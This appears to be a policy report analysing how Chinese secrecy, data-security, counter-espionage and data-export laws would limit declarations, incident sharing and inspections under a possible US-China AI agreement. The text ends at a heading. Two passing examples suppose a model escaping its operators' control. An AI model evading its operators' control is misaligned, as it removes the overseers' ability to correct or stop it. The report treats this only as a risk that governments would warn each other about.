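# Chinese secrecy, data security and cross-border data laws as obstacles to transparency under an international AI agreement

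## What an AI agreement would ask China to reveal, and which laws apply

An international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be a treaty, or a looser arrangement between governments, in which states accept limits on how they build the most powerful AI systems or at least agree to tell one another what they are building. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such agreement. Researchers have nevertheless worked out in some detail what one would need, and nearly every design depends on facts that a government would rather keep secret, such as how many AI chips the country has, what its companies are training on them, and what has gone wrong. In China, the State Secrets Law, the Data Security Law, the Counter-Espionage Law and the rules on exporting data govern whether foreigners may obtain such facts. Whether these laws would block an agreement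 or only subject it to official approval depends on exactly what the agreement requires.

### Three kinds of transparency

A declaration is a report that a party must make to the other parties or to the treaty secretariat, the international body that receives declarations and sends inspectors. An AI agreement could require declarations of models (what a company has built and how it tested it) and of training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. The declaring government writes the document itself and so keeps much of the control over what information leaves the country, but the other parties need a way to check that the document is true.

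Governments would exchange information on incidents and risks as the need arises, with no fixed schedule. For example, one government might warn another that a model has escaped its operators' control, or share what its testers have learned about a dangerous capability. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance, lists sharing knowledge about AI risks among the agreements that states could verify today, provided the sending state finds the danger of misuse tolerable. This condition matters a great deal in practice because a useful warning about a weakness usually has to describe the weakness.

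On-site inspection would require China to reveal the most. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres to assess their size and check that the hardware meets the agreed rules. At a chip factory, they would work out how many chips the plant produces. At an AI developer, they would interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and perhaps review code. A visit to a data centre would probably not expose a forbidden training run unless the chips there log their own activity, so inspection tends to need record-keeping alongside it.

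Some checking doesn't require permission from the state being checked. Satellites can detect cooling equipment and waste heat, and Chinese secrecy law doesn't apply to American satellites. Analysts can also study power consumption, customs records and large payments. These methods show only roughly what a country is doing, though, and Harack and colleagues consider them of limited use for learning what a data centre is computing. Wasil and colleagues also count whistleblowing among the methods that don't require permission. That seems optimistic for China, where an insider who reported to a foreign body could hardly avoid the secrecy and espionage laws.

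### The reference agreement

A concrete design makes it easier to see where those laws would apply. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, uses a deliberately demanding reference case between the United States and China. Mark Daley is chief AI officer at Western University in Canada. Neither government has proposed his scheme.

The reference agreement is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and newer systems can exceed that.

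The agreement prohibits any training run above a set amount of compute unless the party declares it beforehand and opens it to monitoring. National law in each country requires AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to produce tamper-evident records, which show traces of any later alteration. A treaty secretariat, which the two countries govern jointly, receives narrowly specified records of chip use and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence points to a breach, the secretariat may request managed access, which is inspection under limits the parties agree on beforehand, such as a list of covered equipment, a fixed route through the building or a restricted set of questions. The parties also agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

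The scheme is meant to warn each government about AI systems the other is developing, and it doesn't cap what either country may build. Daley acknowledges that he assumes a lot. The scheme appeals to governments that expect AI development to continue and doubt that a small lead will become a lasting monopoly. A government that believes it is about to win outright has little reason to join. Limiting the scheme to two countries is also a simplification, because other states host relevant chips and cloud services.

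Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation. They thought states would be able to do so after about five years of serious effort on hardware and institutions.

### What access gives away

States rarely accept monitoring of this depth, even where it would save both sides money and reduce the danger to them. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a conflict between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough of a state's arming to assure the other side that the state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states keep arming.

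To confirm how much compute a training run used, an inspector needs four numbers, or good substitutes for them: the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed the laboratory achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Multiplying them gives the total. For example, ten thousand chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But the number of chips is part of the country's inventory of a strategic good, and the share of speed achieved indicates how skilled the laboratory's engineers are, which any competitor would like to know.

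Daley gives a longer list of what a monitor might pick up. A rival could use chip counts, connections between chips, network traffic and the training workload itself to learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. It could also learn which facilities support national security work, since one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. This last possibility is probably the most awkward for any government, because an inspector who has seen the military part of a building will remember it.

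Some older technologies pose the problem more sharply than others. Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A cluster of AI chips falls between the two. It is a large industrial installation that uses a lot of power, but an outside observer cannot tell its permitted uses from its prohibited ones.

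How much access is enough is ultimately a political decision. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismic measurements. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection. Daley expects AI to make such disputes worse. A state that fears espionage hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand still more access. Better analysis does not clearly help, because software that can detect a hidden training run can also be used to infer sensitive information from harmless records. Designers can try to let a state prove compliance without revealing anything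 else, for instance with cryptography, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would hold up against a hostile state.

The United States would face a similar conflict. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which US agencies test advanced models for cyber capabilities before release. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the benchmark that determines which models qualify would be classified, out of concern that a public threshold could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. An American official asked under a treaty to declare which models had crossed that threshold would also need permission to do so.

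### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Diplomacy so far falls well short of the reference agreement. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, the Asia Society called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

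President Trump's visit to China in May 2026 restarted the process. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI. His statement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentions no signed document. The official record does not support some outlets' description of the result as a signed pact. The US government had issued no parallel statement by the time the Asia Society wrote.

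China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to a 24 September announcement by China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told reporters that the United States was proposing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two countries to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026).

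Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit closed, reported that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House and China's State Council then released short texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both texts provide for a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November (by November, in the American version). The American text uses "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council did not adopt it. A treaty would have to define the systems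 it covers in both languages.

Of the three kinds of transparency, these texts mention only the exchange of information on incidents and risks, and only as an intention. Neither government commits in them to declaring a model or a training run, or to admitting an inspector. The incident channel is the closest thing to a reporting duty, but the published wording does not oblige anyone to use it. In November Bessent spoke of each side being able to send prompt warnings about its own models, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The texts also have no confidentiality clause, so a Chinese official who passed on details of an accident would have no published American commitment about who else might read them.

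The November round was to take up harder matters. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the round as due that month.

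Beijing has meanwhile pursued its own multilateral project. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote cooperation and global governance in AI. It lists no duty to report models or incidents, admit inspectors or protect information that members hand over. This is weak evidence about the full agreement, since a news summary can omit provisions. But the foreign ministry's stated aims for the organization, such as narrowing the AI divide and answering the wishes of the Global South, do not suggest a body designed to check on its members.

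### The four bodies of law

Suppose the reference agreement were in force and a Chinese developer planned a run above the threshold. The developer would report to China's national authority, the government office that each party names to collect declarations and accompany inspectors. The authority would then send a declaration abroad. The data centre would keep records, some of which would go to the treaty secretariat. If the records looked wrong, foreign inspectors would ask to enter the building and question the staff. At least one Chinese law could apply at each of these steps. Most of these rules require official approval before disclosure, while the Counter-Espionage Law works mainly through investigation and punishment.

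The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, revised the 1988 State Secrets Law on 27 February 2024, effective 1 May 2024. A state secret is a matter that affects national security and interests, that officials have classified by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a set time. The revised law also covers work secrets. These are information that a state body or a unit that handles secrets produces or obtains, and that is not a state secret but would cause some harm if it leaked. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection and local secrecy offices enforce the law.

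The Data Security Law, which took effect on 1 September 2021, covers recorded information of almost any kind, not just government files. It gives special protection to "important data", whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest, and stricter protection to a smaller category, "core data". Its blocking provision forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without Chinese approval. Ministries enforce the law in the industries they regulate, the police and the state security organs enforce it within their own fields, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, coordinates the oversight of online data.

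The Counter-Espionage Law, first passed in 2014, is the law most likely to worry individual inspectors and the engineers who answer their questions. The current version, which took effect on 1 July 2023, widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data, materials and items that concern national security and interests. The Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus enforce the law.

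The Cyberspace Administration issues and applies the data export rules. Since 1 September 2022, a company that wants to send important data abroad has first had to pass the Administration's security assessment of the proposed export. On 22 March 2024, the Administration relaxed the rules for many ordinary commercial transfers but kept the assessment for important data.

The Asia Society's list of Chinese bodies with an interest in the AI talks includes several of these enforcers, among them the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security. Other ministries have had the main public role in those talks. The foreign ministry led China's delegation in Geneva in 2024, and the commerce ministry announced the dialogue of September 2026. Neither is the chief enforcer of any of the four bodies of law, so a Chinese negotiator could promise a declaration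 that another agency would have to approve.

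## How information about AI becomes a state secret, and who may release it

Companies initially hold most of the facts that an AI agreement would need, such as the size of a training run or the number of chips in a data centre. Chinese law defines a state secret partly by procedure, so these facts become state secrets only when an authorised official classifies them. The rules are in the 2024 State Secrets Law and in the Implementing Regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, revised in July 2024. Officials who introduced the Regulations warned that digital storage had made leaks more varied and harder to notice, according to China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024).

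### What officials may classify, and which officials

Article 13 of the law sets two conditions. The matter must concern national security and interests, and a leak must be capable of harming them. It must also belong to one of seven fields:

- major decisions on state affairs
- national defence and the armed forces
- diplomacy and foreign affairs, including matters that China has promised foreign parties to keep confidential
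- economic and social development
- science and technology
- national security work and criminal investigation
- anything else that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection determines to be secret

AI could come under several of these seven fields. A cluster that trains models for the army falls under defence, and a national plan for computing power falls under economic development. The last field is open-ended, so a negotiator cannot assume that a subject is excluded because it is missing from the other six.

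The clause on promises to foreign parties could help an agreement. If the reference agreement bound China to keep American declarations confidential, Chinese officials could classify them, and anyone in China who leaked one would face the penalties for leaking a Chinese secret. But few people in China could then read the declarations, because Article 21 limits knowledge of a secret to the smallest group the work requires. That might exclude the independent Chinese researchers best able to judge an American declaration.

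Officials assign each secret to one of three levels. The English names below follow the translation of the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). Other translators name the two lower levels differently.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Longest normal term | Who can normally assign the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial state bodies, and bodies they authorise |
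| Secret | Serious | 20 years | The same bodies, plus those of larger cities and bodies they authorise |
| Confidential | Some harm | 10 years | The same bodies as for "secret" |

These terms are maximums, and officials may choose shorter ones. They must review their secrets every year, and a secret lapses when its term ends unless they have extended it beforehand. If they cannot fix a term, they set a condition for declassification instead. Even so, ten years is so long in AI that a treaty secretariat would have no use for a training record that old.

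The official who handles a matter proposes its secrecy level, how long it should stay secret and who may know about it. A classification officer, either the head of the body or someone the head has named, then approves or rejects the proposal. Under Article 16 of the Regulations, a body that delegates classification authority must do so in writing, and the recipient cannot delegate it further. The police and the state security organs classify matters in their own fields.

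This system applies awkwardly to private AI developers. Most of the law's duties fall on "organs and units", which Article 7 defines as state bodies and units that handle state secrets. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, a note by an American law firm, reads Article 8 as obliging every organisation to appoint someone to protect secrets, whether or not it is likely to see any. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 7, because Article 8 also uses the term "organs and units". Article 5 obliges every company and citizen to keep state secrets, but that duty doesn't give them the power to make information a state secret.

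A developer can also enter the system by accepting a classified contract or by sending a report to a ministry that then classifies the contents. If it accepts a classified contract, the state body must sign a confidentiality agreement with it. Article 18 of the Regulations requires officials to classify a document that summarises, edits or elaborates on an existing secret at the same level as that secret. A national authority that wrote its declaration by summarising a classified report would therefore produce another classified document.

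The revised law encourages officials to mark which passages of a document are secret, so an authority could try to write the declaration from the rest. Whether a secrecy office would accept the result as unclassified probably depends on how much the remaining passages imply about the secret ones.

### The Party's role

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection is a state agency, but Article 3 places secrecy work as a whole under the Communist Party. A central leading body for secrecy work sets strategy and coordinates "major matters". A comparison by NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, shows that the 2010 law had no such article. Provinces have the same structure. Henan's secrecy measures, in force since February 2026, put Party secrecy bodies in charge at each level and make the government's secrecy offices responsible for administration.

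WilmerHale goes further and says the central body decides what counts as a state secret, who may disclose it and when. The article itself is less specific and gives the body no express power over individual documents. Still, an agreement that let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would surely be a major matter, and classification officers would be unlikely to release information for it until the Party body had settled the policy.

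### Catalogues and doubtful cases

Classification officers work from catalogues. Under the 2025 Provisions on the Classification of State Secrets, each catalogue has a main text, which sets out the basic scope of secrecy in an industry or field, and a list giving each item's name, secrecy level, secrecy term, permitted readers and the tier of government at which it arises. If a catalogue listed the chip count of a large AI cluster, a negotiator could find there most of what they needed to know about that figure's secrecy.

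Article 15 requires publication of the catalogues only "within a relevant scope", so officials decide who can read them. It is unclear from the law and the Regulations whether any catalogue covers AI training. An American negotiator would have to ask a Chinese counterpart, who might need permission to answer.

The 2024 revision also changed who writes the catalogues. The 2010 law required the secrecy administration to set them with the foreign ministry, the police, the state security ministry and other central bodies. The revised law lets it set them alone or with other relevant central bodies. The provision no longer names the foreign ministry, which led China's delegation to the Geneva talks on AI.

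New technology will often fall between the entries. Article 25 of the Regulations deals with matters that seem to meet the law's definition but appear in no catalogue. Suppose a developer tells the national authority that it plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the official finds no entry for training runs. If the official thinks the figure might qualify, the procedure is as follows:

1. The official proposes a level, a term and a list of permitted readers, and protects the figure as if it were already secret.
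2. Within 10 working days, the authority refers the question to a secrecy office. A central body refers it to the National Administration. Other bodies refer it to their provincial office unless they have proposed the top level.
3. The secrecy office decides within another 10 working days.

The whole procedure can take four weeks, or longer over a holiday. A declaration made well before a training run could wait that long. A warning that a model had escaped its operators' control would be needed sooner, so officials would have to decide beforehand what such warnings may contain.

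Disputes over classification could take even longer. Under Article 26, a body that disagrees with a classification first raises the issue with the body that made it, and may then appeal to a secrecy office. The article sets no deadline for either step. Until the dispute is settled, everyone must protect the matter at the highest level that any side has claimed. A ministry could therefore keep chip counts out of a declaration for some time by claiming a high level and responding slowly to challenges.

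The penalties probably encourage caution too. Article 58 provides for disciplining officials who fail to classify something they should have, or who classify something they shouldn't have, if the consequences are serious. But a leak is visible and investigators can trace it to a person, while a late or incomplete declaration caused by overcaution rarely has one obvious culprit.

An engineer also cannot assume that information is not secret because it carries no stamp. Under Article 53, investigators who suspect a leak ask a secrecy office whether the matter is a state secret and at what level. The office decides by applying the law and the catalogues, which the engineer may never have seen. It normally has 30 days to answer and can take another 30.

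### How harmless data can become secret

Article 36, which has no counterpart in the 2010 law, deals with secrets that emerge when someone combines data. Suppose a county government publishes a planning notice for one AI data centre, a power company announces a supply contract for another, and the operator of a third advertises its chips to customers. None of these facts needs protection on its own. But a list of several hundred such facts, with the location, power supply and chip count of every site, would show how much computing power China has and which few sites an enemy should attack first.

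The article requires secrecy offices to guard against leaks that arise from combining data, and it requires state bodies and secret-handling units to protect data that becomes a state secret once combined. The head of the secrecy administration said the change was meant to bring the law into line with the Data Security Law. The same list of sites might also count as important data, which has its own export procedure.

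Article 36 doesn't specify how many records make a list secret. On a strict reading, it doesn't create a new kind of secret either, because the combined data must still satisfy Article 13 and someone must still classify it. Even so, it gives officials a reason to withhold a record that would be harmless alone.

This matters for the reference agreement because the treaty secretariat's main job is to combine data. Chinese officials could approve each record separately, and the secretariat would then combine the records abroad into a list that those officials would have classified. A careful reviewer would have to consider what each record might reveal when combined with later ones. Reporting chip numbers in broad bands would make the combined list less informative, but it would also make it easier to leave out a cluster without being noticed.

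### Science and technology secrets

Research has its own secrecy rules. The 2015 Provisions on Science and Technology Secrecy, issued by the science ministry and the secrecy administration, cover plans, programmes, projects and results that relate to national security and interests. Officials can therefore classify a state AI project before it has produced anything, and declaring a training run in advance could disclose a secret plan even if the finished model were later made public.

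The Provisions keep the law's procedural requirement, so a technique isn't secret merely because it is advanced. But "interests" is a broad word, and an official could easily apply it to a training method that gives Chinese developers an advantage over American ones. The case for secrecy is weaker for methods and model weights that developers have already published, but an inspector would want their unpublished records, such as those showing how efficiently a laboratory uses its chips.

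Science and technology authorities administer these rules, while the secrecy offices supervise. Central ministries guide the work in their own industries. For an AI laboratory with state research funding, this could give another office a say over a declaration.

### Work secrets and regulators' files

A regulator's file on an AI company may be off limits even if it contains no state secrets, because it may contain work secrets. Under Article 64, information can be a work secret if leaking it would have "certain adverse effects", even if the leak would not harm national security. Article 73 of the Regulations requires each central body to define the work secrets in its own field and report the list to the secrecy administration.

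Work secrets include information that a state body obtains from others, such as AI companies. If the Cyberspace Administration asks a developer for safety test results before a model's release, the regulator's copy may be a work secret because a state body acquired it while doing its job, even though the developer's own copy remains ordinary business information unless another rule applies. Developers would report to the treaty secretariat through the national authority, so their information could become a work secret on the way.

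Geotechnopolit's blog commentary *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* considers the alarm about work secrets overdone. It compares them to controlled unclassified information, the US category for sensitive but unclassified government information, and traces the term "work secrets" to China's 2005 Civil Servant Law. On this view, the rule mainly binds government staff. But WilmerHale worries that officials could stretch it to cover information that companies gather through ordinary research and due diligence.

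The text favours the narrower reading, since it ties a work secret to the functions of an official body or secret-handling unit. That reading protects a foreign company that does its own research, but it wouldn't help a treaty secretariat or foreign government seeking files held by those bodies, including the regulator.

Work secrets carry lighter penalties than state secrets but are also less clearly regulated. The Regulations provide for discipline when a serious leak occurs, but neither text sets a maximum term for work secrets or a procedure for releasing them to foreigners. Article 64 leaves their management to separate measures. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection*, a law firm's note on the revision, described those measures as still to come. An agreement would need to mention work secrets expressly, because permission to release state secrets might not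 cover them.

### Releasing a secret to foreigners

Chinese law allows officials to give state secrets to foreigners. Under Article 30 of the 2010 law, a body that needed to provide a secret in the course of foreign exchange or cooperation had to obtain approval from the relevant department of the State Council or of a provincial government. It also had to sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The same conditions applied when foreign employees needed a secret for their work.

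Article 37 of the 2024 law replaced this with a requirement that bodies providing secrets to foreign recipients follow "relevant state provisions". It expressly covers disclosure to organisations that foreigners have set up inside China, so opening an office of the treaty secretariat in Beijing probably wouldn't avoid the procedure. Article 44 of the Regulations restores part of the old wording. The body must carry out a review and assessment, sign a confidentiality agreement and ensure that the recipient meets the secrecy requirements.

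Together, these articles would permit a declaration that contained state secrets, and managed access in which inspectors learned some secrets under an agreement. The published text no longer names the approving authority, so a foreign government can tell that approval is possible but not whom to ask. Neither article gives the criteria for the assessment or sets a deadline, and "state secrecy provisions" could refer to rules that officials circulate only among themselves.

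The duty to supervise the recipient could also cause trouble. It makes sense when the recipient is a foreign engineer working at a Chinese institute, but a treaty secretariat that the United States and China govern jointly could hardly let a Chinese ministry inspect its filing system unless an American agency could do the same.

Article 28 bans posting or shipping secret documents and storage media out of China, and requires approval for carrying or transmitting them abroad. The Regulations forbid anyone to take top secret material out of the country unless other state rules allow it. An agreement that relied on continuous electronic reporting would therefore need approval for the channels used to send the reports as well as for their content.

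Inspection raises a harder problem of proof. The Measures for Investigating and Handling Leak Cases, in force since 2018, treat a secret as leaked if it has gone beyond its permitted readers and nobody can show that unauthorised people did not learn it. If inspectors walked past an uncovered screen in a data centre, and this took classified information beyond its permitted readers, the operator would have to prove that the inspectors had learned nothing, which is almost impossible. Covering equipment and setting the inspectors' routes in advance would therefore protect the host's staff as well as its secrets.

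Officials can also avoid the release procedure by declassifying the information. Under Article 24, the body that classified a matter, or its superior, may declassify it early if disclosure would no longer do harm. Under Article 20, if a body has kept a matter secret while deciding or handling it and later chooses to make it public, official publication counts as declassification. China could publish a total for its declared training runs this way. Declassification would suit a confidential chip inventory much less well, because every other country could then see it too.

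### Whether the revision widened official discretion

Commentators disagree about how much changed in 2024. Geotechnopolit argues that most of the amendments update the law for new technology or clarify existing rules. Article 15 now requires officials to keep the scope of secrecy necessary and reasonable. Legislators added this after some members of the Standing Committee and local representatives asked for safeguards against overclassification. Reviews of existing secrets are now annual, and officials may mark the secret parts of a document instead of classifying the whole document.

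NPC Observer's comparison supports much of this. The seven fields, the three levels and the maximum terms are the same as in 2010. Some apparent improvements also predate the revision. Under the 2014 interim rules on classification, officials already had to classify as little and as precisely as possible, so the same principle in the 2025 Provisions is not evidence of new restraint.

WilmerHale emphasises the discretion the law gives officials. It objects to the vague definition of a state secret, the Party's formal role, work secrets, and a new power in Article 17 to delegate classification authority in special circumstances. The worry about delegation seems somewhat overstated, because only national or provincial secrecy offices can use the power, and only when normal authorisation will not work. Baker McKenzie takes a middle position, calling the definition broad and vague but expecting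 the new requirements to add some certainty and to have little effect on the ordinary business of most multinationals. It advises high-tech companies to take more care.

The revision's effect on the Party's role is harder to assess. A 2024 note by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, concluded that the revision increased the Party's influence over secrecy work. The head of the secrecy administration said Party leadership was a long tradition that the law now records. Both may be right, because writing the tradition into law makes it harder for an official to treat the Party body's view as advice.

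Official language since then doesn't point to restraint. *“4·15”全民国家安全教育日* (任, 2026), a secrecy-education article for China's national security education day, argues that secrecy work must reach every area into which national security expands. The article is exhortation and has no legal force, but both governments increasingly speak of AI as a matter of national security.

Judging by the texts, the revision clarified classification more than it extended it, and most of the wide discretion that worries foreign lawyers already existed in 2010. For release, however, the new law removed a published rule about who approves it, and the Regulations only partly replaced that rule. The change to release matters more for an international agreement, because a negotiator can work with a broad definition of secrecy if it is clear who can grant an exception.

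### Travel by people who know secrets

Secrecy rules also restrict the people who hold the information. Article 45 requires staff in secret-bearing posts to get approval before leaving China, and officials must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. Under the Regulations, these staff must also have secrecy training before a trip and report on relevant matters while abroad. The 2010 law had the same approval rule, but the revision added foreign travel to the restrictions that apply for a period after someone leaves such a post. During that period, the person may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the rules, which is narrower than the complete travel ban some commentary describes.

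In 2026 news organisations reported similar controls on AI researchers at private companies. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed prior approval to travel, according to an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). On 28 September Bloomberg added that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips. According to Newtalk's earlier account of that report, this was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the families of all restricted staff were covered. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the list of restricted people to grow.

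The legal basis for these controls is uncertain. If the researchers hold secret-bearing posts, Article 45 of the State Secrets Law is enough to restrict their travel, but nothing in that law restricts their families' travel. 吳 presents a State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September as the basis for tighter limits. Article 4 of the regulation, available in English as Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules, such as those on technology exports, in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for such a ban, although it caps two other kinds at three years. Officials need not tell the person the reasons if doing so could affect national security.

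That power applies to people who have broken a rule and doesn't require law-abiding engineers to ask permission to leave China. 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, likewise find that the regulation creates no general requirement for exit approval, though it links technology export control to travel. CISTEC reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear basis for exit bans wherever national security might be at risk. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its "wide remit" only from actual cases.

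Exit controls on prominent AI figures don't seem to have depended on the new regulation. CISTEC's August 2026 note cites media reports from March 2026, before the regulation, that Chinese authorities had barred the chief executive of Manus, a Chinese AI company that Meta was acquiring, from leaving the country. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the purchase, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

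The immediate difficulty for the reference agreement would be staffing. The treaty secretariat would need Chinese engineers who understand large training runs, and Beijing has reportedly begun to restrict travel by many of the best qualified. If the secretariat were outside China, the government could decide, trip by trip, which engineers could go there to explain a disputed record. An agreement could require each party to let named technical experts travel, but China would first have to be willing to name them.

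## When data may leave China: important data, core data and security assessments

An unclassified record can still need official permission to leave China. Much of what an AI developer holds will never reach a classification officer, and for such records the Data Security Law and the export rules made under it matter more than the secrecy system. Article 3 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines data as any record of information, electronic or not. That covers model weights (the numbers that a training run produces and that make up the finished model), the logs of the run, a spreadsheet of the chips in a data centre, and safety test results, even on paper. An engineer's spoken answer to an inspector probably isn't data in this sense until someone writes it down.

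The definition of important data is broad, but most data can leave China freely. Global Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration said in April 2025 that its export rules apply only to important data and personal information. Companies can send other data abroad without applying to the Administration, unless secrecy or export-control law prohibits it. Whether a declaration needs the Administration's approval therefore depends largely on how officials grade its contents.

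### Ordinary, important and core data

Article 21 of the law grades data by how much they matter to economic and social development, and by the damage that would follow if someone leaked, altered or misused them. Data that are neither important nor core count as ordinary.

The fullest definition of important data is in the Network Data Security Regulations, which the State Council issued in September 2024. WilmerHale's *China Finalizes the Network Data Security Management Regulations* (2024) translates it as data from specific fields, groups or regions, or data of "a certain scale or precision", that could directly threaten national security, the economy, social order or public health if compromised. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) lists the usual fields as national defence, nuclear energy, biosecurity, macroeconomics and public healthcare. The list does not include AI, but it is open-ended.

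The reference to scale and precision has much the same effect as the secrecy law's article on combined data, because an exact national chip inventory is far more likely to qualify than one data centre's count. Reporting chip numbers as broad ranges might therefore keep a declaration in the ordinary grade.

Core data are data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood and major public interests. The law sets no procedure for exporting them. Tang, Gon and Ma (2021) presumed in *The Next Stage of Data Export Compliance*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, that core data could not leave China at all. The law contains no such ban, but a company that breaks the core data rules and harms national interests faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan and possibly prosecution. Of the items in the reference agreement, a national chip inventory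 seems the most likely to be core data, while one company's test results seem much less likely.

State secrets fall outside this grading system. Under Article 53, they are governed by the State Secrets Law, so a classified chip count can be released only through the secrecy procedure. Under Article 54, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, sets separate rules for military data. An operator whose cluster serves both commercial and military customers could need approvals under all three systems for one declaration.

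### How a company learns that its data are important

A national coordination mechanism for data security oversees the catalogues of important data, and each ministry and region draws up the detailed catalogue for its own field. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a survey by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), calls the catalogues "spotty" and finds no unified list precise enough for an organisation to be sure whether its data counts as important. Entries are scattered among technical standards, industry rules and the lists of free trade zones, and regulators also designate some data case by case.

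The industrial standard is probably the most relevant to AI. According to *An Overview of the Developments in China's Data Security and Important Data* (Zhou, Gao and Zhao, 2026), from the law firm JunHe, it covers 20 industries, including electronics, software and IT services. Its criteria include source code and design documents for export-controlled products, data relevant to AI security, and unclassified data used to produce classified material. If a ministry used a developer's training logs to write a secret report, the logs could become important data even though nobody had classified them.

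A developer starts the process by sorting its data, comparing them with the standard, approving a list internally and filing it with the regulator. The regulator then tells the developer which data it has confirmed as important, or publishes the designation. In practice, officials sometimes pass on their requirements at meetings.

In May 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said that a company generally need not seek an assessment for important data if the authorities have neither notified it nor publicly designated its data as important, and that officials will not punish the transfer as an illegal export of such data. Once notified, a company that wants to keep exporting the data has two months to apply for an assessment. The Administration confirmed in October 2025 that it would not extend this deadline, according to Zhou's translation of the official answers in *China's Cross-Border Data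 Transfer*.

An AI laboratory might not want to rely on that protection. The Administration's assurance covers one kind of violation, and the laboratory's lawyers would reasonably worry about the others. Yin and colleagues warn that unapproved exports of high-technology data relevant to national security are likely to bring enforcement, possibly by the police or the state security organs. They also note that a company must know its data are important before it can apply, so a laboratory in doubt has no obvious way to get a ruling in advance. A published catalogue entry for training records, even a restrictive one, would help a treaty more than the current lack of one, because it would let the laboratory apply.

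### The security assessment, step by step

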